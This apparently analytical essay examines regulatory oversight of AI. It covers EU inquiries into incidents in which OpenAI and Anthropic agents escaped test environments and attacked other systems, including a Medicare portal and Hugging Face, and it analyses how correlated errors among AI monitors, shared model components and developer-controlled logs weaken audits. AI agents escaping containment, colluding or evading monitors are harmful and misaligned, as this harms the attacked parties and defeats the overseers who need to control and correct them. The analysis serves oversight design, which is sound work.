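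The Commission used its new powers within about three weeks of getting them. In late August, it sent its first requests for information to about ten developers of the most advanced models, with questions about safety, and to about 20 companies, with questions about copyright and training data. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen gave these figures in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

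On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about their agents' escapes. By 9 November, the companies had replied and the Office was analysing their answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. Faster analysis by the Office would not help with incidents that the developer has yet to discover.

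The two companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

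By 4 December, 141 days had passed since Hugging Face disclosed the break-in:

- 17 days until the Commission could use its powers
- 96 days until it sent the specific questions
- 18 days until the companies answered them
- 10 days of assessing the answers, so far

AI could have shortened the last of these periods and part of the second. In the second, the Office wrote its first requests, waited for replies and began to read them. Even if reading took 30 of the 141 days and AI had made it instant, 111 days would have remained, all of them before the formal investigation began.

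That investigation may first have to settle whether the AI Act's exemption for testing covers the escapes. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official argues that it doesn't, because although the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, they do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest the escapes could instead be treated as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If a company challenges either view in court, software could help both sides write their arguments, but judges would still have to decide the case.

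### Two new leaders in 110 days

Developers keep releasing models during this process. The leading model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmark results into one score, has changed 17 times since February 2024. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The Medicare case's 110 days equal 2.2 of these seven-week periods. Analysis at ten times the speed would reduce this to 1.7, while discovery on day 1 and notice within 72 hours would reduce it to 0.6. The two years between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers equal about 15 periods.

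A new leading model can be only slightly better than the last, and The Decoder notes that the jumps between leaders have become smaller. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise by about 4 points in 110 days and about 3 points in 83 days. Four points is roughly the difference between two OpenAI models, o1 from December 2024 and o3 from April 2025. By this measure, faster analysis would only slightly reduce how far the overseer is behind.

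A decision can also remain useful after newer models have replaced the one that caused the harm. An order to monitor agents during tests and report break-ins within 72 hours applies to the developer's next model too, while an order to retrain a particular model loses most of its value when the developer withdraws that model. Overseers who can't keep up with new releases should therefore direct their orders at a developer's practices wherever possible.

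### When everyone else uses AI too

Companies and the public can use AI to send regulators more material. If the amount to analyse grows by a factor of v, the formula becomes

new time = T × (1 − p + pv/k).

In the Medicare example, with analysis ten times faster, three times as much material would raise the total from 83 days to 89. Ten times as much would cancel the saving, and 20 times as much would raise the total to 140 days, longer than without AI.

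AI can easily increase the number of comments an agency receives. In 2019, Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, had an early language model write 1,001 comments on a plan to change Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, in Idaho. He submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments. People who later tried to tell such comments from real ones did no better than chance. The campaign in Southern California that sent more than 20,000 AI-generated comments to the air pollution authority was far larger. These numbers don't show how much extra time the agencies needed.

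The formula probably underestimates how much time AI can save on work that software can do alone, because a regulator can buy more computing power. The British tool Consult sorted 50,000 responses in about two hours, and sorting twice as many need not take much longer. But the formula also underestimates how much time people will have to spend, because it treats that time as fixed. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 complaints a month and a person has to examine one in 20. If AI helps the public write 10,000 complaints, the number that need a person rises from 50 to 500, and faster sorting doesn't reduce it. Appeals are even harder to speed up, because each one needs a judge.

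In an interview with the Financial Times, Sheldon Mills of the FCA used the phrase "arms race" to describe regulators' need to adopt AI to keep up with the industry, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). The phrase also suits a flood of filings, which Mills was not discussing, because both sides could spend more on AI without correcting anything sooner.

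Regulators have one advantage because they often decide how people may submit material. They can merge identical comments, limit the length of a filing, and require a company to answer each question separately and identify the document that supports each claim. They have less freedom with appeals, where a strict limit could deprive someone of a fair hearing.

### What 27 days are worth

Saving 27 of 110 days may seem modest, but it can prevent much more than a quarter of the harm if the harm is growing quickly. Suppose that companies are adopting a faulty model so fast that the harm it does each day doubles every 30 days. The total harm by day t is then proportional to

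2<sup>t/30</sup> − 1.

By day 110, the total harm is 11.7 times that of the first 30 days. By day 83, it is only 5.8 times as much, so cutting the time by a quarter halves the harm. AI tools can therefore be useful even though they can't shorten hearings or legislation. This halving applies only while the harm is still growing this way. If the harm stays the same each day, cutting the time by a quarter prevents a quarter of it.

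The argument is even stronger for earlier discovery. Cutting the process to 56 days would reduce total harm to 2.6 times the harm of the first 30 days, which is less than a quarter of the total by day 110.

The Medicare break-in doesn't fit this pattern, because OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept its access. But time still mattered, since OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July, 23 days after the portal break-in. The faster analysis in September came too late to help OpenAI tighten its controls before that attack. If OpenAI had discovered the portal break-in within a few days, it would have had almost three weeks to do so.

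## When the overseer's model shares the developer's errors

Faster analysis doesn't help if it misses the fault. A developer usually tests a model and repairs what it finds before an overseer examines it, so the remaining faults are mostly those the developer's checks missed. If the overseer's tool runs on the same model as those checks, or a similar one, it may well miss them too. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in accepted an extreme version of this risk when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse agents that partly ran on the same model.

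### Where shared mistakes come from

Developers take much of their training data from the same public sources, so a misconception common on the web can end up in many models. They also use similar methods to turn a raw model into an assistant, and sometimes train one model on another's output. Two systems may also contain the same parts. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, list the underlying model, the data used to adapt it, the tools it connects to, the safety filters and the computers it runs on. They expect that a hidden instruction that hijacks a developer's agent will also tend to deceive a monitor from the same model family.

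Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

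Some faults are also hard to find. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice only after a very long conversation, two checkers with nothing in common could both miss it because neither tried a conversation that long.

### How often both checkers miss a fault

Suppose that checker A misses a share p<sub>A</sub> of all faults and checker B misses a share p<sub>B</sub>. The share that both miss is

p<sub>A</sub>p<sub>B</sub> + r√(p<sub>A</sub>(1 − p<sub>A</sub>)p<sub>B</sub>(1 − p<sub>B</sub>)),

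where r is the error correlation, the degree to which the two miss the same faults more often than chance would produce. The first term is what chance alone gives, and the second is the extra overlap. If each checker misses 20% of faults, the results are:

| Error correlation r | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

If the correlation r between the two checkers' misses is 1, the second checker finds nothing the first one missed. The correlation can reach 1 only if both checkers miss the same share of faults. If one misses 20% and the other 40%, r can be at most about 0.61, because the better checker always finds some faults that the other doesn't.

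### Adding a tool or replacing people

Consider a developer whose own check misses 20% of faults, and an independent human team that misses 40%. An AI tool that misses only 20% looks like a clear improvement on the team. But if its error correlation with the developer's check is 0.8, the result depends on whether it joins the team or replaces it:

| Who checks after the developer | Calculation | Faults that escape everyone |
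|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 20% |
| Human team | 20% × 40% | 8% |
| AI tool instead of the team | 4% + 0.8 × 16% | 16.8% |
| AI tool and human team | 16.8% × 40% | 6.7% |

Replacing the team with the tool more than doubles the number of faults that go undetected, even though the tool is twice as accurate by the usual measure, the overall miss rate. That rate is misleading because it includes faults that the developer would have found anyway. Of the faults that the developer missed, the tool misses 84%, while the team misses only 40%.

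With these miss rates, replacing the team with the tool does harm only if the correlation is above 0.25. A tool that missed less than 8% of all faults would beat the team at any correlation, because the faults that two checkers both miss can't outnumber those the better one misses.

The example also assumes that the team can examine every system, which a small office can't do. If the team had time for only a quarter of them, it would miss about 17% of faults, slightly more than the tool alone would. An overseer with very few staff could reasonably prefer a correlated tool that covers every system, though it would do better to use the tool on all of them and the team on as many as possible.

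Adding the tool helps only if people keep working as carefully as before. The last row of the table assumes the team's misses are independent of the other two checks. If the team relaxes after the tool reports no problem, and misses 48% of the remaining faults instead of 40%, the benefit disappears. The team should record its findings before it sees the tool's.

### Do more capable models make the same mistakes?

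*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. It measures the similarity between models with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would choose the same answer. If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, chance agreement is about 65%, because independent models would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on a little over 1%. If the two models actually agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.42. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement. The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model assigns to every option instead of only its final answer.

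Goel and colleagues first tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. They had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult benchmark covering 14 subjects, in their own words. Nine judging models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families then marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the official solution. Models more similar to a judge tended to get better marks from it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks.

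Much of this correlation does not reflect bias, because accurate models deserve good marks and also tend to resemble a capable judge. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained for every judge. For example, the largest Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. When the same two models answered the questions as multiple choice, which needs no judge, the Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. An overseer that used this judge to compare the two would have ranked the less accurate model higher.

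The second test covered 130 models on MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, another set of difficult questions. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

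AI oversight can still improve as models improve, even if their errors become more correlated, because better models also make fewer mistakes. If two checkers each miss 20% of faults with a correlation of 0.2, 7.2% escape both. If they improve until each misses 10% but the correlation rises to 0.56, 6% escape both. The second check contributes less, though, because it now catches 40% of the faults the first one misses, down from 64%.

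The study has other acknowledged limits. It shows a correlation between similarity and good marks but can't prove that one causes the other, and it measures similarity only on multiple-choice questions. CAPA also can't be used as r in the formula above. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) explains that equal agreement scores can hide very different correlations, so a score of this kind is useful only for preliminary screening.

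Kim and colleagues independently found the same trend, that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. They used a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened 60% of the time on one set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on another, compared with 13% by chance. When they used models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers that it would not have given. This underrating is a problem for an overseer that checks new models with an old one.

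### Nine judges worth two votes

An overseer could ask several models and take a majority vote. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Nine judges at r = 0.5 count as 1.8. Adding more hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 in this case. The formula comes from survey sampling, where interviewing ten members of one family reveals less about a country than interviewing ten strangers. It measures how much independent information a panel provides, and doesn't say how accurate the panel is.

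*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent ones. If only the difficulty of each question had linked their errors, a majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72% of the time, barely above the best single model's 71.8%. On two further sets of questions, the best single model clearly beat the majority vote.

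When all nine AI judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such questions. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Choosing different suppliers barely helped, because models from the same family made errors only slightly more alike than models from different families did. The pair with the most similar errors, Claude and Gemini, came from different suppliers.

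The nine judges counted as only 2.67 votes even on the questions where at least 80% of the people agreed. This check matters because many questions in the full set may have no clear answer, so a judge that disagreed with the majority on them wasn't necessarily wrong. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports a similar result for a panel of 32 models on questions from the same collection. By the same formula, that panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes.

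The models in Kohli's panel are no longer the leading ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The three models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Five much weaker open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.20. These results are consistent with those of Goel and colleagues, though the study is not an exact replication because it measured error correlation instead of CAPA.

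The figure of 0.56 is uncertain because a judge that is right 92% of the time makes only about 32 mistakes on 400 pairs. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 0.68. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the correlation, since good judges will all disagree with a wrong answer. If 4% of the key were wrong, and two judges each independently made real mistakes on another 4%, both would score about 92% and their errors would appear to correlate at about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key made little difference for their weaker judges, but those judges made so many mistakes of their own that a faulty key would matter less.

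These measurements make it possible to check the value of 0.8 in the earlier example. It is higher than the average correlation in any of these panels, and is more plausible if the overseer and the developer use the same model. Lower values give these results:

| Error correlation of the AI tool with the developer's check | Tool replaces the team | Tool joins the team |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (weaker open-weight models) | 7.2% escape | 2.9% escape |
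| 0.39 (Kohli's panel) | 10.2% escape | 4.1% escape |
| 0.56 (three leading models of 2026) | 13.0% escape | 5.2% escape |
| 0.80 (the example above) | 16.8% escape | 6.7% escape |

With the human team alone, 8% escape, so replacing the team would still do harm at the correlations measured among leading models, though less than in the example. The comparison is rough because these studies tested judgements about short texts, and nobody knows whether errors in a safety audit are equally correlated.

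### Combining different models

Defenders of AI oversight can reply that an overseer can choose models that make different errors, and the evidence partly supports them. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the average error correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding the five weak models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, up from 1.88. The larger panel was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 90.0% for the six leading models. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%, so a more diverse panel isn't always more accurate.

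Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. In every case they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and, by their measure, 25% to 56% more diverse. They removed models ranked in the top six for accuracy and added models ranked 15th or lower. But they chose and scored the panels on the same questions, so the gains could be smaller on new ones.

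*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, gives another reason not to dismiss panels. Its panel of 21 versions of judging models was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed every individual judge. Kohli's panel didn't, so an overseer has to test its own panel rather than rely on either result.

An overseer looking for faults can investigate whenever any of its models raises an alarm, rather than relying on a majority vote. A weak but different model can then be very useful. If a model misses 35% of faults, about the error rate of the open-weight judges, and has a correlation of 0.07 with the developer's check, about 8.3% of faults would escape both. That is half as many as with the more accurate tool in the main example and almost as few as with the human team. However, this approach produces more false alarms, which someone has to check.

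Several tools built on the same model don't offer this benefit. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a method from reliability engineering that divides a checker's misses into those caused by shared parts and those it makes independently. If the developer's check and all the tools share the same parts, the share of faults that escape the developer and k tools is

s + (1 − s)q<sup>k+1</sup>,

where s is the share of faults that everyone misses because of the shared parts, and q is the share of the remaining faults that each checker misses independently. The main example corresponds to s = 16.7% and q = 4%. With one tool, 16.8% of faults escape, and with a hundred tools, 16.7% still do.

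### People miss the same hard cases too

The comparison between the tool and the human team favored the team by assuming that its misses were independent of the developer's. Engineers tested this kind of assumption in the 1980s, when some hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and choosing each result by a vote among the programs' outputs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked separately but used the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with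 those of a program they had already tested extensively.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. One involved checking whether three points lie on a straight line. When they do, the angle at one point between the other two can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The students hadn't copied from each other, and programs from the two universities often failed on the same tests. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make the same mistakes there.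 Ordinary testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. From the start, they had limited their claim to one small program and accepted that several versions could still be more reliable than one, though less reliable than a calculation that assumed independence would predict.

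People judging text also share mistakes, though perhaps fewer than models do. Kohli estimates that human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same questions, about twice as many as the nine models. The estimate is rough because it comes from drawing ten answers per question at random from the 100 available, which treats people as interchangeable.

The overseer's choice between a human team and the tool depends on how much the team's misses overlap with the developer's. If the correlation between their misses were 0.3, 13.9% of faults would escape both the developer and the team, instead of 8%. That is still slightly better than using the tool in place of the team, which would let 16.8% escape. Above a correlation of about 0.45, the tool would let fewer faults escape than the team. An independent team therefore has to differ from the developer in practice, for instance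 by including people who don't come from AI companies and by using other test methods. A team that only repeats the developer's tests could easily exceed 0.45.

### When the choice is between a correlated check and none

Many overseers have no human team for the tool to replace. For them, the relevant comparison is the first row of the main example, where the developer checks its own work and 20% of faults escape. The tool reduces this to 16.8%, which is a worthwhile improvement if the tool is cheap and nobody treats its approval as strong evidence.

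Overconfidence in the tool's results could easily do more harm than the tool does good. Hossain and colleagues had five open-weight models compare good and bad answers using two prompts each, which gave ten votes per question. They tested whether the difference in votes was statistically significant. In one category, 28% of the samples gave a significant result only if the test treated all ten votes on a question as independent. A regulator that cited such a result as evidence for an order could lose in court when the developer's expert redid the calculation without that assumption. It would be safer to report the result together with the number of independent votes that the panel's ten votes are equivalent to.

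### Measuring the overlap

An overseer can estimate the error correlation, r, between its own tool and the developer's check before it relies on the tool. It could prepare 100 models or systems with known faults and run both on them. If each misses 20, and 17 of those misses are shared, then r = (0.17 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.8. If only four are shared, r is 0.

The simplest measure is the tool's miss rate on the faults that got past the developer, which is 17 out of 20 in the first case. The overseer should test its human team on the same faults, because it can't tell which checker adds more without testing both. Twenty faults are too few for a precise estimate, but enough to distinguish the tool's 85% miss rate from the human team's 40%.

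Planted faults may differ from real ones, as the experiments with hidden behaviours showed, so the overseer should also record real faults found later and which checks missed them. As with audit scenarios, the developer must not see the planted faults in advance, or the overlap could look smaller than it is.

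## Who supplies the overseer's tools and evidence

An overseer can measure how far its tool's mistakes overlap with the developer's, but the result holds only while the tool stays the same. If the tool runs on a rented model, the model's owner can change, restrict or withdraw it. The overseer often needs records from the same company too. A developer can damage an investigation in any of these ways without meaning to deceive anyone.

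### What a developer can change, withhold or get wrong

| The overseer depends on the developer for | The developer could change | It could withhold | It could get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | How the model behaves, through an update | Weights and training data | How well the model recognises some faults |
| Continued access | Prices, usage limits and safety filters | The whole service, for instance after a security incident | How much capacity the overseer needs in a crisis |
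| Records | What it logs and how long it keeps the logs | Trade secrets and users' private conversations | Which records belong to the incident |

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in depended on OpenAI for the model, the computing credits and the transcripts. The US Department of Transportation has a milder form of this dependence. It plans to draft rules with Google's Gemini, and its road-safety agency regulates the self-driving cars of Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google.

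Customers who rent a model can inspect very little of it. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (Lim, 2026) describes what a regulated organisation, such as a national payments operator, can typically see. The organisation has no access to the base model's training data, weights, architecture or internal activity, and the vendor runs the serving software. The contract may give the customer full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, but rarely a record of its internal steps. A regulator that rented a model would have much the same access.

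Lim also notes that testing a model before use is less useful if the vendor can change the version without notice. If an update raised the share of serious complaints that a triage tool misses from 5% to 8%, the regulator's staff probably wouldn't notice, because they don't see the complaints that the tool ranked too low.

Renting also exposes the overseer's work to the developer. The overseer's questions and documents pass through the developer's servers, and the questions alone can reveal what the overseer suspects. A contract can forbid the developer to keep or read this material, but the overseer can't inspect the servers to check.

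After the July break-in, OpenAI deactivated the internal model that most of the attacking agents had used. If a developer had to deactivate a commercial model for the same reason, every oversight tool running on it would stop working just when overseers had an incident to investigate.

Having few suppliers makes this worse. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, warn that financial services rely on a few vendors' models, which makes both the firms' and the regulators' models vulnerable to attack. If a bank and its regulator use the same model, one attack could disable both the bank's system and the monitor meant to detect the failure. Kurshan and colleagues propose dividing oversight among separate components at firms, regulators and auditors, with different designs and vendors and some spare capacity. They illustrate the idea with research on trading agents that learned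 to manipulate simulated markets, but they don't test whether their system would work.

Dependence on records is the hardest kind to notice because an incomplete file can look complete. OpenAI's first transcripts covered less than half of the July attack. OpenAI seems to have missed the rest rather than hidden it, since it later helped measure and fill the gap.

An unaltered record can still mislead if it is incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that checked 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because it might not have read them completely. In 74 of these cases, the company's software had stopped reading at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A digital signature on such a file would prove that nobody had altered it, but would not reveal whether the end was missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore recommend that every important record show whether the reading finished, what the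 record was drawn from and what was left out.

### Grading independence from 0 to 3

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the independence of an audit's controller, technical components and evidence separately, each from 0 to 3:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Which components the two sides share | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited system or its operators | The same model and version, filters, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the audited AI agent |
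| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Tools, filters or hosting, but with a different model version | The company that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | At most a cloud provider | A company that invents a record before securing it |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI components, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

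The whole audit gets the lowest of its three grades, because someone who wants an undeserved good result needs to exploit only one weakness. An auditor appointed by a regulator would still get 0 if it used the developer's own model to read the developer's account of itself. If a supplier won't disclose where its model comes from, the grade for components can't exceed 1. An AI system may gather evidence, but a named person has to sign the opinion.

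The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in would score as follows:

- **Controller: 2.** METR and Redwood Research are separate organisations, but OpenAI invited them and they had no enforceable right of access.
- **Components: 0.** Some of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that the investigators used. For the others, which ran on a different OpenAI model, the grade might be 1.
- **Evidence: 1 at best.** OpenAI kept and collected the transcripts. Conclusions that rest on messages the agents could have edited would get 0.

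The inquiry as a whole would get 0 despite its careful work, because the scale measures independence rather than quality. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a badly designed audit with a high grade provides only "well-attested irrelevance". They also treat a person who repeats a check as free of shared AI components, so the claims the investigators verified by hand deserve more trust than the overall grade suggests.

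The investigators could have raised the grade for components to 2 by running an unrelated model on their own computers. The evidence would then have been the weakest part. Logs that nobody could secretly rewrite would have raised the inquiry's overall grade to 2. A 3 would have required an authority with the legal power to appoint and pay the investigators.

A single grade can hide large differences between audits. By Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, audits with an overall grade of 1 could detect anywhere from none to about half of the faults of the type they are worst at finding. In about 5% of comparisons between differently graded audits, the one with the lower grade did better. An auditor should therefore publish all three grades, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend.

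### Where the 5.9% figure comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate that a conventional internal audit would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They calculated this figure from assumptions rather than from observed audits.

Their example is an AI agent that checks a company's invoices. A second agent from the same model family audits it, using the provider's logs, and an internal team reports what the second agent finds. The calculation goes like this:

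1. Each agent misses 10% of faults. Out of 1,000 faults, the first agent therefore misses 100.
2. Shared components cause 90% of these misses, so the second agent misses the same 90 faults.
3. The second agent catches nearly all of the other ten, or 9.9 on average.
4. The team reports 60% of what the second agent catches, which leaves 5.9 of the 100.

The 90% and 60% figures are assumptions. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the first from 80% to 95% and the second from 40% to 80%, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation leaves out faults the human team would find by itself, so it doesn't show how well a real audit department performs.

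The 5.9% applies to two types of fault: a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning and a duplicate invoice with a different payee. The audit finds nothing for two other types: an operator who rewrites the log and two agents that secretly cooperate. That result follows from the assumption that ordinary logs contain no trace of such faults, so it doesn't depend on the percentages.

The comparisons between audits are more useful than the individual figures. An outside firm that uses the same model family as the company it audits finds 8.9% of the type of fault it is worst at finding, even with tamper-evident logs. An internal team with different components and the best evidence finds 51.6%, or 30.6% under a less generous assumption. If these figures are even roughly right, hiring an outside auditor that uses the same model family achieves little. But the calculation assumes that an internal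 team reports 60% of its findings, and a team whose managers wanted a clean result might report far fewer.

### What the remedies cost

Six remedies could make an overseer less dependent, but each works on only part of the problem:

| Remedy | Dependence it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A second model family | On the developer's model, and on access if one supplier fails | A second bill, and staff time when the models disagree |
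| Models on public computers | On access, and on a model that changes without notice | Servers and engineers, even in quiet months |
| People repeating key checks | On any model | Expert hours |
| Planted test faults | None directly, but they show when the model gets worse | Writing new cases and keeping them secret |
| Tamper-evident logs | On the developer's honesty and care after it has written a record | Changes to the developer's systems |
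| A tested manual fallback | On access | Staff who stay in practice |

The analysis in the July inquiry cost $400,000. At similar prices, repeating all of it with a second model would have cost about another $400,000, and repeating a random tenth about $40,000. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, a model from another family and vendor catches 50.9% of the faults that the developer missed, compared with 9.9% for the same model. They derived the higher figure from Kohli's panel of nine AI judges, which labelled short texts, so it may not apply to audits.

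An overseer can keep a copy of an open-weight model on its own computers, where no supplier can update it or switch it off. Hugging Face did this with GLM-5.2 in July. The overseer can also examine the model's internal activity, which customers of a rented model usually can't. But the overseer still depends on whoever trained the model, and has to do its own upgrades when better models appear. Several regulators could share the servers, since they are unlikely to all have a major incident in the same week.

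People can repeat only a small part of such an analysis, so they should focus on the claims that its conclusions depend on. Checking 200 quoted passages in context, at 15 minutes each, would take 50 hours. Checking quotations doesn't reveal what the model left out, so people should also spend some of their time reading passages that the model rated as unimportant.

The regulator could detect the silent update in the earlier example by planting serious complaints with known answers among those the triage tool handles. With 1,000 planted complaints, misses would rise from about 50 to 80, while chance would typically change the count by only about seven. With 100, a rise from five to eight could easily be chance. If the tool runs on a rented model, the planted complaints pass through the developer's servers. The developer could accidentally train on them, and the tool would then do better on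 the test than on real complaints. The regulator needs a contract that forbids such training, and new test complaints in case it happens anyway.

Tamper-evident logs give each record a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. The system combines these codes and regularly sends the result to an outside witness. If someone later rewrites a record, the combined result no longer matches the witness's copy. This takes little computing, but the developer has to build the system and may not do so unless the law requires it. The EU AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but doesn't require them to be tamper-evident, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out.

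Such a log can't show what the developer never recorded, and it preserves false entries as well as true ones. Secure hardware can also prove which program produced a record. Ghanem and Al-Bander caution that a related method, which would let outsiders verify a model's computations mathematically, isn't ready for the largest models.

Whether a manual fallback is realistic depends on volume. If a regulator receives 1,000 complaints a month and a person needs ten minutes to sort each one, the work takes about 170 hours, roughly one full-time job. Nobody can sort the FCA's 32 million daily transaction reports by hand, so the fallback there would have to be simpler software with fixed rules. Either way, the overseer should occasionally switch the AI tool off for a day to test the fallback.

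An overseer with little money should probably start with human checks, planted faults and a second model run on a sample, because it can introduce them without anyone's permission. Better logs may matter more, but they need the developer's cooperation or a legal duty. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated the effect on an audit that scores 1 for its controller, components and evidence of raising one of those scores to 3. A better controller raised average detection by 5.8 percentage points, different components by 19.2 and better evidence by 19.4. Only better evidence helped with faults that the audit had been unable to see at all.

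### Auditors in Illinois and California

Existing standards mostly concern the controller. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for organisations that certify how companies manage AI, covers impartiality but not shared components or the integrity of evidence, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander. Three American state laws signed in 2026 have a similar emphasis:

| | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | Who admits auditors | Status |
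|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Nobody, but auditors must be competent | Signed on 6 July 2026, with compulsory yearly audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Whoever wants an assessment | The assessed company may pay | A state agency designates them | Signed on 9 September 2026, with criteria due by 1 January 2028. Use is voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | Not specified | The audited company may pay | A state agency registers them | Signed on 9 September 2026, with compulsory registration from 2029 |
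| Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | By agreement with the developer | By agreement | Nobody | Voluntary, made in September 2026 |

Of the three states with laws on large AI developers (California, Illinois and New York), only Illinois requires an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

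The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits developers and their auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits audit fees that depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor every year, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The Act already lets a state agency charge large developers for its administrative costs under the Act. A legislature could extend that charge to pay for state-appointed auditors, which would raise the controller's grade from 2 to 3.

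The audit covers only one section of the Act, which requires developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The developer writes the plan, so the auditor largely checks whether the company follows its own plan. The Act doesn't prohibit using the developer's model for the audit or require tamper-evident logs, so an audit with a grade of 0 could be legal.

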